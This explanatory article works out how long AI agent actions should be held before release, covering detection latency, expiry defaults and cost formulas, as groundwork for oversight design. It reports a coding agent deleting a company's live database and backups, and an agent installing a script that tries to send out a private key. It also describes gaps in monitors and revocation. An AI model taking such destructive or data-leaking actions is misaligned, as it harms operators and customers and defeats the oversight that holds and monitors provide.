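# How long AI agent actions should be held before they take effect

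## What a hold is and when it can help

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or paying bills. Many of these actions stay inside a computer that the operator controls, and the operator can reverse them. Others reach a bank, a customer or the public, and nobody can simply take them back. A hold is a deliberate delay between when an agent produces an action and when the action takes effect outside the system. The delay gives people and automatic checks time to find a mistake, but it also slows every action that was fine, so its length matters. Researchers have run few direct experiments on timed delays for agents, and much of the evidence on length comes from related systems such as payments and software package updates.

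In an invented example, a company's agent mistakenly creates a €7,400 payment for a supplier's €2,400 invoice at ten in the morning. No error message appears, because the supplier's account exists and the company's balance covers the payment. At three every afternoon, a bookkeeper compares the day's payments, both sent and pending, with the invoices.

With no hold, the money leaves at ten. The bookkeeper finds the mistake at three and has to ask the supplier for €5,000 back, which may take a phone call or a lawyer. With a ten-minute hold, the money leaves at ten past ten, and the bookkeeper still has to ask for it back at three. The hold has only delayed the company's correct payments by ten minutes. With a one-day hold, the payment is still pending at three, so the bookkeeper cancels it and enters the right amount. But every other payment arrives a day late, including the one to a haulier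 who won't load the truck until the money is there.

A ten-minute hold is useless here only because of the bookkeeper's timetable. If the company also ran a program that compared each payment with its invoice within a few seconds, ten minutes would be far longer than the program needed.

### Holds and the safeguards that resemble them

Release is the moment a held action takes effect and nobody can simply cancel it anymore. The payment is released when the bank executes the order, and an email is released when the mail server hands it on for delivery.

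A hold can be timed, ending after a set period unless someone or something objects, or it can last until a named check has finished, however long that takes. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built the second kind for agents that use outside tools. Their software puts each outward-facing action into an "effect outbox", with its destination and a record of the earlier results that fed into it. Once the task is far enough along to judge as a whole, the software validates the steps together and releases or cancels the held actions. They wait because single steps can look harmless. For example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a chat message to colleagues. Each step is routine, and the leak is visible only to someone who sees all of them.

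A permission prompt is different because it requires a person to decide immediately. Someone who sees "Pay supplier €7,400?" at ten o'clock, without the invoice at hand, may well click yes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also describes how an approval can be out of date by the time the action runs, and how an approved call can still leave changes that the person did not approve.

An undo acts after release and restores the earlier state. It works well for files but badly for most of what agents do to outsiders. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), when an agent triggers a payment by mistake, the controlling software is left with little more than an identifier for the request and the option of a compensating action. A compensating action is a new action that repairs the damage, such as a refund request or a correction email. It needs something that reverses the original action,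 and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a sent email as the standard case where no such thing exists. The repair may also come too late. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases where the repair succeeds but an outside consequence of the original action survives. For example, a corrected quote does little for a customer who has already turned down another offer because of the wrong price. Agent builders also seem to have put little work into reversal so far. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues coded 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

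Monitoring detects faults without delaying anything. A bookkeeper's check at three o'clock can stop a payment that is still pending, but if the money left at ten, the same check is only monitoring. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to check agents, likewise says that checks on a finished run are useful for auditing but cannot prevent harm during the run. Chen and colleagues tested defences modelled on existing practice on 45 risky workflows they had constructed. The defences stopped 14 before the effect took place, caught 5 only afterwards, and missed 26.

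The most familiar timed hold is Gmail's misleadingly named "Undo Send". When Google (2009) introduced it, the company explained that the feature could not retrieve an email that had already gone; "it just holds your message for five seconds". By the time the feature moved into Gmail's regular settings, users could choose a hold of five to 30 seconds (Kokalitcheva, 2015).

### The older rule for output

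The idea comes from fault-tolerant computing, where engineers save a program's state at intervals so that after a crash it can restart from a saved state instead of from the beginning. Restarting does not undo the program's effects outside the computer. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* gives the examples of a printer, which cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has dispensed. So before any output leaves, the system must make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. Engineers call this the output commit problem. *A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* (2020) gives the same reason for it in software that processes continuous flows of data, where output cannot be retracted once it is sent. The output therefore has to wait until a known event. Under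 the patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, for example, a message may leave the system once storage holds a log of every earlier message that helped to cause it.

A wrong payment comes with no such event. The company could fully satisfy the older rule by logging the €7,400 order and everything that led to it, and the amount would still be wrong. The rule deals with systems that lose track of what they did. Elnozahy and colleagues limit their survey to failures in which a process stops. In *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) also studied bugs that corrupt a program's state for a while before it crashes. They found that for more than 90% of application faults, saving enough work to hide the failure from the user also meant saving the state that would make it happen again. But even they assumed that a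 program detects its fault and fails before it produces incorrect output.

Agents regularly break that assumption. A wrong agent action can fail silently, with a plausible but incorrect effect and no error, as Althoubi (2026) argues in *Look Before You Leap*. Althoubi measured this on a benchmark of 640 code edits. When edits located their target by line number and the file had shifted by a single line, 99.1% of the files ended up corrupted, and the editing step raised no alarm. (A shifted file is a planted fault, so the figure describes how that editing format fails and says nothing about how often agents meet the situation.)

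Hardware engineers face a milder form of the same problem. *Understanding Soft Errors in Uncore Components* (2015), on transient faults in the parts of a chip outside its processor cores, notes that output should be held until there is no chance the system will roll back to a point before it, so errors must be detected quickly to avoid long waits. The delay in such a system depends on both how quickly errors are detected and how far back the system must rewind, whereas the delay for an agent's payment depends almost entirely on how quickly errors are detected.

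### Three conditions

A hold can help only if the error can be discovered before release, someone can still cancel the action, and releasing it would do more harm than the delay. The wrong payment meets all three conditions under the one-day hold. It fails the first under the ten-minute hold, which ends before the bookkeeper looks at three o'clock.

Some errors appear only after an action takes effect, so no hold is long enough to catch them. Suppose a manufacturer's catalogue wrongly lists a spare part for a certain pump, and an agent orders it. The order matches both the request and the catalogue. The mistake comes to light only when a mechanic tries to fit the part, which can't happen until the order goes out. Software can sometimes get round this by letting consequences play out in a copy. In an example from Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, an agent follows an outside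 guide and installs a small script in a code repository. The installation looks like ordinary setup. The monitoring software keeps the change in a copy that only the agent can see, without allowing or refusing it, and the agent carries on working. Later the script runs and tries to send out a private key, and that attempt exposes the script before it reaches the real repository. This works for files, but a copy of a supplier order can't show whether the part fits.

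A hold helps only if someone can still cancel the action, and current agent software often fails this condition. For example, an agent may send an email from one branch of its work while another branch is paused for approval, so that when the operator clicks "reject", the email has already gone. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents and found none in which pausing, cancelling or timing out a run reliably stopped its outside effects. The tests used minimal programs written to show that the failure exists. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models issued their changes one at a time, and the flaw was mostly not triggered. Still, a hold that relies on such a pause may not stop the action. A hold also fails if nobody is there to cancel. If an agent produces a mistaken payment on Friday evening under a one-day hold, and the office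 is empty until Monday, the payment goes out on Saturday evening without anyone having checked it.

Users can also prevent cancellation by bypassing the hold. A bypass is any way of avoiding a hold, such as turning it off, granting blanket permission or doing the action by another route. If a clerk tires of the one-day wait and pays suppliers through the bank's own website, the bookkeeper can't stop those payments by cancelling anything in the agent's queue.

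Whether a hold helps depends partly on whether the loss it prevents outweighs the harm of waiting. For example, an agent might send colleagues the link to a call that starts in five minutes. A wrong link does little harm, because someone can ask for the right one. A ten-minute hold would catch some wrong links but deliver every right one too late to be useful. The rarer wrong links are, the weaker the case for a hold, because it delays the right ones too.

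### What happens when the time runs out

When a hold expires and nobody has responded, the system can either release the action or cancel it, and the designer must choose which. Gmail released it. Google told users that a message would still be sent if they closed Gmail or the browser crashed during the five seconds. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that records and controls agents on personal computers and treats an expired hold as a rejection. Whenever an action is rejected or its hold expires, the system also takes from the agent a fifth of the resources reserved for that action, to discourage agents from probing the limits with many requests.

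This choice of default matters as much as the length of the hold, because it changes what a longer hold does. Suppose the bookkeeper is ill on the day of the wrong payment. If the default is release, €7,400 goes out the next morning. If the default is cancellation, neither the wrong payment nor any of the correct ones go out. Under release by default, a longer hold catches more errors and delays more sound actions. Under cancellation by default, no error takes effect just because nobody responded, however short the hold is, and a longer hold mainly gives people more time to approve sound actions. A "one-day hold" can therefore mean a day to object or a day to consent, and the second is close to a permission prompt with a deadline.

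The better default probably depends on what silence means in the particular case. Someone who has just pressed "send" on an email is still looking at it, so five seconds of silence is decent evidence that they are happy for it to go. If an agent proposes at night to delete a customer database, silence most likely means that nobody has seen the proposal, so cancelling is safer. But cancelling does harm if the agent's overnight proposal was to block a stolen password.

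A hold that lasts until a check finishes also needs a default outcome, because the check may not finish. In Cordon, an action that was pending when the system crashed is still pending after the restart. That protects against an accidental release, but an action that stays pending long enough is effectively cancelled without anyone deciding to cancel it.

Holding an action carries a further risk, because circumstances may change before it is released. During a one-day hold on a payment, the supplier may send a credit note or a colleague may pay the invoice by hand, so a payment that was correct when the agent produced it would now be too large or a duplicate. Zhang's system checks the agent's permissions again after a person approves a held action, in case they have changed. Rejecting every action whose circumstances have changed would be too crude, though. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng,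 Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent trying to put a stored data snapshot into use. A routine audit note and a failed quality test both advance the snapshot's version number, but only the failed test makes it unsafe to use. A check of the version number alone would react to both. The check at release has to establish whether the reasons for the action still apply, which for the payment means whether the invoice is still open and for what amount.

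## How long agent errors take to surface

A faulty action passes through four phases before it is stopped: the fault becomes visible somewhere, someone or something notices it, someone understands it, and a cancellation takes effect. Detection latency is the time from when an agent produces a faulty action to when someone or something notices the fault, so it covers only the first two phases. A hold has to cover all four, because a bookkeeper who notices a wrong payment, for example, still has to work out what is wrong and get the bank to drop the order.

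In the invented case of the €7,400 payment, the error is visible at ten in the morning, because the €2,400 invoice is already on file. The bookkeeper notices it at three, so the detection latency is five hours. Suppose she needs another 20 minutes to rule out a second invoice, and the bank needs ten minutes to process a cancellation. A five-hour hold would release the payment just as she noticed the error, so the company needs a hold of at least five and a half hours.

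More generally, let F(t) be the share of faulty actions whose fault is noticed within time t, and let r be the time it then takes to understand the fault and stop the action. A hold of length h catches at most F(h − r) of the faulty actions. An r of half an hour hardly matters to a one-day hold, but an r of eight minutes leaves only two minutes of a ten-minute hold for noticing the fault. A company can shorten r by pausing the clock on suspicion alone, so that the bookkeeper can look for the second invoice afterwards.

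### Two designs with a calculated window

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AGNT2*, design a system in which AI agents hire and pay one another. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The system processes transactions in batches, and each batch stays open to challenge for an hour. Ruan and Zhang derive the hour from what an honest monitor would have to do in the worst case:

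| Phase | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Retrieve the data behind the batch | 1–5 minutes |
| Recompute the batch and compare the results | under 1 minute |
| Construct a proof of the error | under 1 minute |
| Submit the proof and get it onto the ledger | under 5 minutes |

They estimate the total at about 8 to 12 minutes, so the hour is five to seven times that long, to allow for outages and for monitors that have to restart. They would consider 10 to 15 minutes enough if the ledger could record a proof within seconds. They allow four hours for disputes between two agents that deal over a private channel, because both sides' machines may be offline at once. These are all design estimates, and nobody has yet run the system in production.

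The calculation only works for errors that a monitor can find by repeating the computation. A monitor can check an account balance this way but not an agent's translation, because language models usually give varying output for the same input. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the software connecting an agent to the ledger would sign a well-formed but wrong answer like any other. They leave disputes about quality to later work and suggest that buyers who need more assurance add a checking agent. The detection phase, one minute in the calculation, might therefore never end for a mistranslated contract, and extending the window to a week would not help unless someone read the translation.

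*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) compares the length of a hold with the time it takes to stop an action. In its example, Alice lets an agent trade on her behalf, and any trade above $10,000 waits for 64 blocks. A new block, which is a batch of ledger entries, arrives every 12 seconds, so the hold lasts about 13 minutes. If Alice revokes the agent's permission, the revocation takes about 20 blocks, or four minutes, to become final.

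Suppose Alice sends the revocation five blocks after the agent submits a trade. It becomes final at block 25, and the trade fails when its turn comes at block 64. If she sends it at block 50, it becomes final at block 70, and the trade may go through first. Her real deadline is therefore block 44, a little under nine minutes after the trade was submitted. (One step of the paper's proof treats every revocation sent before block 64 as timely, which the block-50 case contradicts.)

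Alice has those nine minutes to notice and understand the problem, but nothing in the design makes it likely that she will. Her alert is based on the agent's response times over a 30-day window. The agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, the alarm allows a deviation of 45, and the platform observes 280. A 30-day figure may change slowly after someone tampers with the agent, so bad trades could pass through the 13-minute hold for days before the alarm goes off. Ramil and colleagues point out that a long observation window delays detection, while a short one produces false alarms. Their hold is long enough for the revocation to take effect, but it saves only the trades still pending when the alert arrives.

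Stopping takes time outside blockchains too. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose permissions are copied to eight gateways, the programs through which it reaches its tools. A server may confirm receipt of a revocation while some gateways still rely on their old copies. A test in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured such a delay in a program that checks an agent's authority before carrying out its commands, and that fetched updates every five seconds. After a revocation, the program took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 seconds at worst, to start rejecting all requests. The average is about half the update interval because a revocation arrives, on average, halfway between two updates. The delay is negligible for a one-day hold but could take up all of Gmail's original five-second hold.

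### Detection within seconds

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) measured how quickly software can detect an incident while an agent is working. They used three kinds of agent, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5: one that writes and runs code, one that acts in a simulated household, and one that operates a web browser. Developers write rules in plain language, such as "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory", and assign each rule to a particular tool. Each time the agent uses that tool, it then checks whether an incident has occurred and, if so, follows the rule's instructions for containing and repairing the damage.

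| Agent | Task execution | Check | Containment and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10.2 s | 6.9 s | 10.5 s |
| Simulated household | 20.8 s | 8.6 s | 22.2 s |
| Web browser | 74.3 s | 11.7 s | 25.9 s |

AIR's checks start after a step has taken effect, so they are monitoring and don't show that a 12-second hold would be enough. Some errors can't be repaired by then, and the paper marks repair as not applicable where, for example, the agent has already posted a sensitive file online. Moving the check into a hold would remove some of the evidence, because there is no copy in the unprotected directory to find until the agent has copied the file.

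Xiao and colleagues suggest adding a short delay between steps so that a small, fast model could judge each step before the agent takes the next one. Their current checks take longer than that, and on safe tasks they made the household agent 44% slower and the browser agent 40% slower.

The times are also short because someone had already written a rule describing each fault. The paper warns against comparing them with security breach figures such as dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected in a network, often days or months. Dwell time includes the period when nobody suspects anything. AIR starts timing when an agent uses a tool that has a rule, so an error nobody foresaw has no check time and doesn't affect the average.

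Subtle bugs seem harder to foresee or recognise than errors such as deleting or copying files. Across all 25 risk categories for the code agent, AIR detected 542 of 567 incidents. All 25 misses were in categories of subtly flawed code, such as a faulty search pattern or a missing default case, and none involved deleting or copying files. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower counts in these categories to runs in which the agent never wrote the intended bug, but they also say they counted only runs that led to an actual incident. Either the checks missed some subtle bugs or the human assessors had trouble deciding whether a bug was there.

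### Whether detection comes before the harm

Whether seven seconds is fast enough depends on how soon the harm follows. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work through this comparison for a trading agent whose borrowing is creeping towards a limit. The distance to the limit is 2 units and the position moves by 0.1 units a second, so it reaches the limit after 20 seconds. The monitor's expected delay is

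Δ × (½ + ln(1/α) / D),

where Δ is the interval between two measurements, α is the tolerated level of false alarms, and D is how much evidence one measurement provides. With measurements every 0.1 seconds, α at 0.001 and D at 0.2, the delay is about 3.5 seconds. Most of that is the time for some 35 measurements, because one noisy reading is too little evidence if false alarms are to stay rare. The system needs another 0.05 seconds to react, and by then the position has used up less than a fifth of the distance.

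If the monitor measures only every 30 seconds, the same formula gives a delay of about 17.5 minutes, far beyond the limit. Even an interval of 0.6 seconds would be slightly too long. Nagaraj and Lee say all their numbers are illustrative, so the example isn't a guide to how often to check a real trading agent. It does show that the interval between checks can matter more than it seems to, because a monitor may need many checks before it can confidently raise an alarm.

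A payment happens in one step rather than moving gradually towards a limit. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't reduce the risk of irreversible actions, but they assume that nobody can intercept such an action. With a hold, the time until harm is the length of the hold. As before, detection and reaction together must take less time than that.

In their model, some faults can never be detected. Suppose every monitor on a coding agent counts destructive operations but none records their targets. If the agent starts running the same number of these operations on the main version of the code instead of a scratch copy, the counts don't change. Adding more counting monitors or waiting longer wouldn't reveal the fault, so the company needs a monitor that records targets. Adding monitors that all read the same log also helps little, because one falsified log makes all of them wrong.

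Other faults in the model can be detected only as their consequences build up, much as the wrong spare part is noticed only when it doesn't fit the pump.

### Effects that take time to appear

Even after release, an immediate check can give the wrong answer. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an hour to repair faults in working business software, such as an online shop or a chat system, under simulated customer traffic. It ran 3,000 attempts across 20 tasks and ten combinations of model and agent software. When an agent declared that it had finished, the traffic continued while an automatic check measured over three minutes whether the service was healthy.

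The agent carried out every step of the reference repair in 1,638 attempts, but only 966 of these passed. Another 340 failed only because the service was still outside its normal limits. Sometimes the repair was sufficient but had not yet taken effect, for instance because a queue of delayed jobs was still draining or a restart was in progress. More often, the original fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that someone had to clean up before the service could recover.

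For a few minutes, then, a repair that only needs time looks much like one that needs more work. One might expect agents that waited longer before declaring success to do better, but they did worse:

| Time between the last correct step and the declaration | Attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes | 441 | 72% |
| 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 60% |
| 10 minutes or more | 143 | 19% |

Task difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. Fu and colleagues compared attempts at the same task and found that agents that declared within two minutes beat those that waited five minutes or more on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, by 20 percentage points on average.

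This doesn't show that waiting causes failure, because the agents chose how long to wait, and those that saw persistent problems had more reason to continue. Many also kept working during the wait, which sometimes hurt their results. Of the agents that made further changes after completing the repair, 53% passed, compared with 70% of those that left it alone. Some moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time, or corrected a limit and then raised it too far. The safest reading is that time helped only where something was already recovering, and that an agent could tell whether it was only by measuring the service under traffic.

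### What incident reports leave out

Public reports of real incidents seldom give the dates needed to measure detection latency. The deletion at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, is relatively well documented. A coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post on 25 April, according to *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026). ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes him as writing that it had happened "yesterday afternoon".

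The post gives the date of disclosure, which shows that the company noticed the loss within about a day, though the company may have noticed within a minute. In other cases, a company can discover an error quickly and publish it months later. Using the publication date as the detection date would then greatly overstate how long errors take to surface.

The deletion was also easy to notice because it had taken effect. Car rental firms lost reservations and couldn't find records for customers arriving to collect their cars. If a hold had kept the deletion pending, the database would have gone on working and nobody would have called. The hosting company, Railway, has since chosen something in between. It now applies a 48-hour "soft delete" to deletions requested by software, as it already did for those made through its website. In a soft delete, the data disappears from use but remains recoverable,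 so customers still notice and the company can still reverse it. That fits what happened at PocketOS, where the discovery came well within 48 hours. (Railway later recovered the data anyway.)

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* also describe losses that the owner could hardly overlook. An agent that enters the wrong tax rate on a few invoices won't make the news, and possibly nobody will ever notice the error.

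A collection of such cases would make detection look faster than it is, even if every date were accurate. Suppose a company's agents make 100 errors a month from January to June. Staff notice 40 of each month's errors on the same day and 30 exactly three months later, and never notice the other 30. At the end of June, the company lists every error it knows of. The list includes all 240 errors noticed on the same day, but only 90 of the 180 that take three months to notice, because staff have not yet noticed those from April to June. Suppose the press then reports half of the listed errors that were noticed on the same day, which tend to be dramatic, and a tenth of the others.

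| Errors from January to June | Total | Noticed on the same day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors made | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| Errors on the company's list | 330 | 240 | 73% |
| Errors in the press | 129 | 120 | 93% |

A one-day hold would give staff time to notice 40% of errors, not the 93% that the press reports suggest. The list also gives the false impression that staff became much quicker at noticing errors, because it shows that they noticed every listed June error in less than a day, compared with 40 of the 70 from January. Even without any new errors, the list would grow to 420 by the end of September as staff noticed older ones, and the share noticed in less than a day would fall to 57%.

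The press could also bias the results in the other direction, since an error that went unnoticed for a year makes a good story too. Any estimate of how strongly reporters favour one kind over the other is a guess. Recent errors are missing only because they have not had time to surface, and the company can correct for this by counting only errors from January to March, which have all had three months. That gives the same 57%.

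However long the company waits, its error count will leave out the errors that nobody notices. To estimate how many there are, the company could have someone check a random sample of old actions against the original documents. It could also plant known errors and see how many its staff find, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones its agents make.

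## Calculating the best length of a hold

The best length of a hold minimizes the combined harm from errors and waiting. Calculating it requires estimates of how often actions are faulty, how much harm a faulty action does, how much harm an hour of waiting does, and how quickly errors are discovered.

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers and each payment waits t hours. Every hour of waiting costs the company c. A payment is faulty with probability p, and a faulty payment loses the company L if it goes out. Without a hold, errors therefore cost pL per payment on average. A hold of t hours catches the share F(t) of faulty payments, so the total expected cost per payment is

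C(t) = c·t + pL·(1 − F(t)).

To find the lowest total, the company can ask at each point whether one more hour is worth it. That hour costs c, and it saves pL times the share of errors that come to light during it. The company should keep waiting while the saving is larger, and stop when the two are equal:

pL·f(t) = c,

where f(t) is the rate at which F rises at time t. The hours already spent waiting don't matter, because releasing the payment won't bring them back.

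The formula counts delay as harmful for every payment, although delaying a faulty one does no harm, so it is accurate only if errors are rare. It also treats the tenth hour of waiting as no worse than the first, which is often untrue, and it leaves out users who bypass a long hold. Finally, it assumes all of L is lost on release. That overstates the loss for some payments but is realistic for many other agent actions. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they examined.

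### Errors that surface at a steady rate

In the simplest case, an error that nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to come to light in any given hour, however old it is. If m is the average time to detection, then F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m) and f(t) = (1/m)·e^(−t/m). Putting this into the stopping rule and solving for t gives the best hold:

t* = m · ln(pL / (c·m)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If m is larger than pL/c, the result is negative, and the best hold is zero.

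Suppose that 1% of payments are faulty, a faulty one loses $10,000, an hour's wait costs $2, and errors take four hours to surface on average. Then pL is $100, and the best hold is 4 × ln(100/8), or about 10.1 hours. (These inputs are invented, and the calculations with them, here and in the variations that follow, come from no published study.)

| Hold | Cost of waiting | Remaining loss from errors | Total |
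|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 4 hours | $8.00 | $36.79 | $44.79 |
| 8 hours | $16.00 | $13.53 | $29.53 |
| 10.1 hours | $20.21 | $8.00 | $28.21 |
| 12 hours | $24.00 | $4.98 | $28.98 |
| 24 hours | $48.00 | $0.25 | $48.25 |
| 48 hours | $96.00 | under $0.01 | $96.00 |

The first hour of waiting saves $22 and the tenth saves $2.33, but the eleventh saves only $1.82, which is less than it costs. The best hold is therefore 10 hours. It still lets through 8% of the errors, because waiting longer to catch more of them would cost more than it saved. A hold of 8 to 12 hours is nearly as good, but a two-day hold is hardly better than none.

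Two small corrections barely change the result. If the formula counted the cost of delay only for sound payments, the best hold would be about two minutes longer. If the company needed half an hour to understand an error and stop the payment, it would add that half hour to the hold, and the total cost would rise by $1.

Software engineers have used the same formula for decades to decide how long to test a program before releasing it. The problem goes back to Okumoto and Goel (1980), in *Optimum release time for software systems based on reliability and cost criteria*. In the version that Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) give in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, each quantity has a counterpart in a hold:

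| Testing a program | Holding an action |
|---|---|
| Expected number of faults in the program | Probability that the action is faulty, p |
| Rate at which testing detects each fault | 1/m |
| Extra cost of fixing a fault after release | Loss on release, L |
| Cost of testing per unit of time | Cost of delay, c |

With these substitutions, their best release time becomes t*, which is zero when testing or delay is too expensive. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the assumptions behind this approach, including a constant detection rate for each fault and immediate, perfect repair. Testers search for faults, but a hold may only let time pass, so the value of m for a hold depends on whether anyone is looking for faults during it.

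Awasthi and Chaudhary also mention the option of not using the software at all if faults after release would be too expensive compared with its usefulness. For the payments, even the best hold leaves an expected cost of $28, so the agent shouldn't make a payment worth less than that to the company. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) includes this choice in a rule for agents that act on stored information. The agent proceeds only if the expected loss is no larger than the loss from abstaining and the probability of serious harm is low enough. In the ideal version of the rule, it also gathers more information only if doing so is worthwhile. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) covers choices in which some options expire during the wait. In that setting, an action that will still be available later can wait if the gain from choosing again is at least as large as the most that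 acting now could add.

### Why slower detection can call for a shorter hold

One might expect that the longer errors take to surface, the longer the hold should be. In the example that is true only up to a point:

| Average time to detection | Best hold | Errors caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.9 hours | 98% | $9.82 |
| 4 hours | 10.1 hours | 92% | $28.21 |
| 10 hours | 16.1 hours | 80% | $52.19 |
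| 18.4 hours | 18.4 hours | 63% | $73.58 |
| 30 hours | 15.3 hours | 40% | $90.65 |
| 40 hours | 8.9 hours | 20% | $97.85 |
| 50 hours or more | None | 0% | $100.00 |

When errors are detected quickly, a hold of a few hours catches nearly all of them. If detection is a little slower, the company needs a longer hold to catch the same share, and the extra hours are still worth their cost. But slower detection also means that each hour catches fewer errors. If detection takes four hours on average, the first hour of the hold catches 22% of the errors and saves $22. If it takes 50 hours on average, the first hour catches 2% and saves slightly less than the $2 it costs. Later hours save even less, so the company should release the payment at once.

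The best hold is longest when the average time to detection is pL/c divided by e (about 2.718). The best hold then equals that average, which is 18.4 hours in the example.

A simpler limit on the length of a hold, pL/c, applies to every pattern of detection. Without a hold, errors cost $100 per payment, and 50 hours of waiting also costs $100, so a hold longer than 50 hours would lose money even if it caught every error. The best hold is usually far shorter than the limit, and with steady detection it is never more than 37% of it.

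Another approach is to choose a hold that catches a fixed share of errors, such as 95%. *On the Quarantine Period for Ebola Virus* similarly treats the length of a quarantine as the time needed for assurance that someone won't become infectious. If errors are detected at a steady rate and detection takes four hours on average, catching 95% of them takes about 12 hours, which is close to the best hold. If detection takes 50 hours on average, catching 95% takes about 150 hours, and the delay would cost $300 per payment to avoid at most $100 in losses.

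Slow detection matters so much here because the company can't go back after release, unlike a computer that can restart from a saved state. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) studied how often such a computer should save if errors go unnoticed for a while. They found that the best interval between saves is roughly √(2Sμ) + S, where S is the time needed to save and μ is the average time between errors. If saving takes six minutes and errors occur every 20 hours on average, the computer should save about every 2.1 hours, however long errors take to surface. An earlier paper by Lu, Zheng and Chien had concluded that slower detection called for longer intervals, but Aupy and colleagues found a mistake in its derivation. Slow detection still wastes time after each error, but changing the interval doesn't reduce the lost time.

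This result depends on keeping every saved state. If the computer keeps only the last few, it may delete the last good one before an error is detected. Aupy and colleagues therefore derive a minimum interval between saves that keeps this risk acceptably low. By their bound, a computer that keeps three saved states and takes four hours on average to detect errors must wait about six hours between saves to keep the chance that a detected error is older than every saved state below 5%. The saved states then reach back at least 12 hours, and an error has to be detected within that time, much as a wrong payment has to be detected before its hold ends.

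### Changing one assumption at a time

**Errors noticed too late or never.** When the company calculates the length, it should leave errors that nobody would ever notice out of pL, because waiting can't reduce their cost. It should also leave out errors that people would notice too late for a hold to be worthwhile. At the invented company in the previous section, staff noticed only 40% of errors on the same day, and the rest after three months or never. At $2 an hour, holding a payment for three months would cost over $4,000, so the calculation should include only the 40%. If staff take four hours on average to notice those errors, the best hold is 6.4 hours and the total cost is about $81, including $60 from errors that no worthwhile hold can catch.

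**Detection at a known moment.** Suppose the company finds errors only when it compares its payments with its invoices at midnight. It should then either release a payment immediately or hold it until the comparison is finished. Holding a payment produced at 10 a.m. until midnight costs $28 and avoids the whole $100. Holding it for 13 hours would cost $126, because the payment would go out an hour before the check. The best length changes during the day, from 14 hours for that payment to seven for one produced at 5 p.m. If the company skips the comparison at weekends, a payment produced at 6 p.m. on Friday would have to wait 78 hours, until midnight at the end of Monday. Holding it that long would cost $156, so the company should release it immediately.

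*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested waits of this kind with agents. When an agent gets no clear answer to a request, the request may still take effect, so sending it again could create a duplicate. The software in the test held the second request until a set time after the first, then checked whether the first had gone through. This worked well if the longest possible delay was short and known. For requests that took effect late, an ideal policy that knew exactly how long to wait succeeded in 99% of cases, but the agents' tasks took 19.5 simulated minutes on average. A unique key on each request, which lets the receiving system recognise a repeat, was more effective than waiting. None of the 432 late cases in which the agent reused the original key produced a duplicate.

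Maintenance engineers face a related choice when they decide how often to inspect a machine. Their "delay time" models describe the time between when a defect becomes detectable and when the machine fails. An inspection prevents the failure only if it falls within that time. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) traces these models to work by Christer in 1982. Unlike engineers, who can't choose when a defective machine will fail, the designer of a hold can choose when the payment goes out. The textbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) describes the delay-time approach as widely applied and needing little data, which is some encouragement for using similarly rough estimates for agents.

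Suppose a program catches 60% of the errors, after an hour on average, and staff notice the other 40% at an even rate between 20 and 24 hours after the agent produced the payment. The saving from another hour falls to $2 after 3.4 hours. Releasing the payment at that point costs $48.80 in total, including $40 for the errors that staff would have caught. Very few errors are found in the next 16 hours, but from hour 20 each hour catches a tenth of all errors and saves $10, so waiting is worthwhile again. A 24-hour hold costs $48.00, slightly less than the 3.4-hour hold.

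The company can't choose between these two holds with the stopping rule alone, so it has to compare their total costs. It also shouldn't compromise between them, because a 12-hour hold costs $64. The saving and the cost also cross at hour 20, but releasing the payment then costs $80, because the company has paid to wait through the quiet hours and stops just before waiting becomes useful. The choice between the two good holds is sensitive to the cost of waiting. If an hour's wait cost $2.20 instead of $2, the short hold would be better by more than $3.

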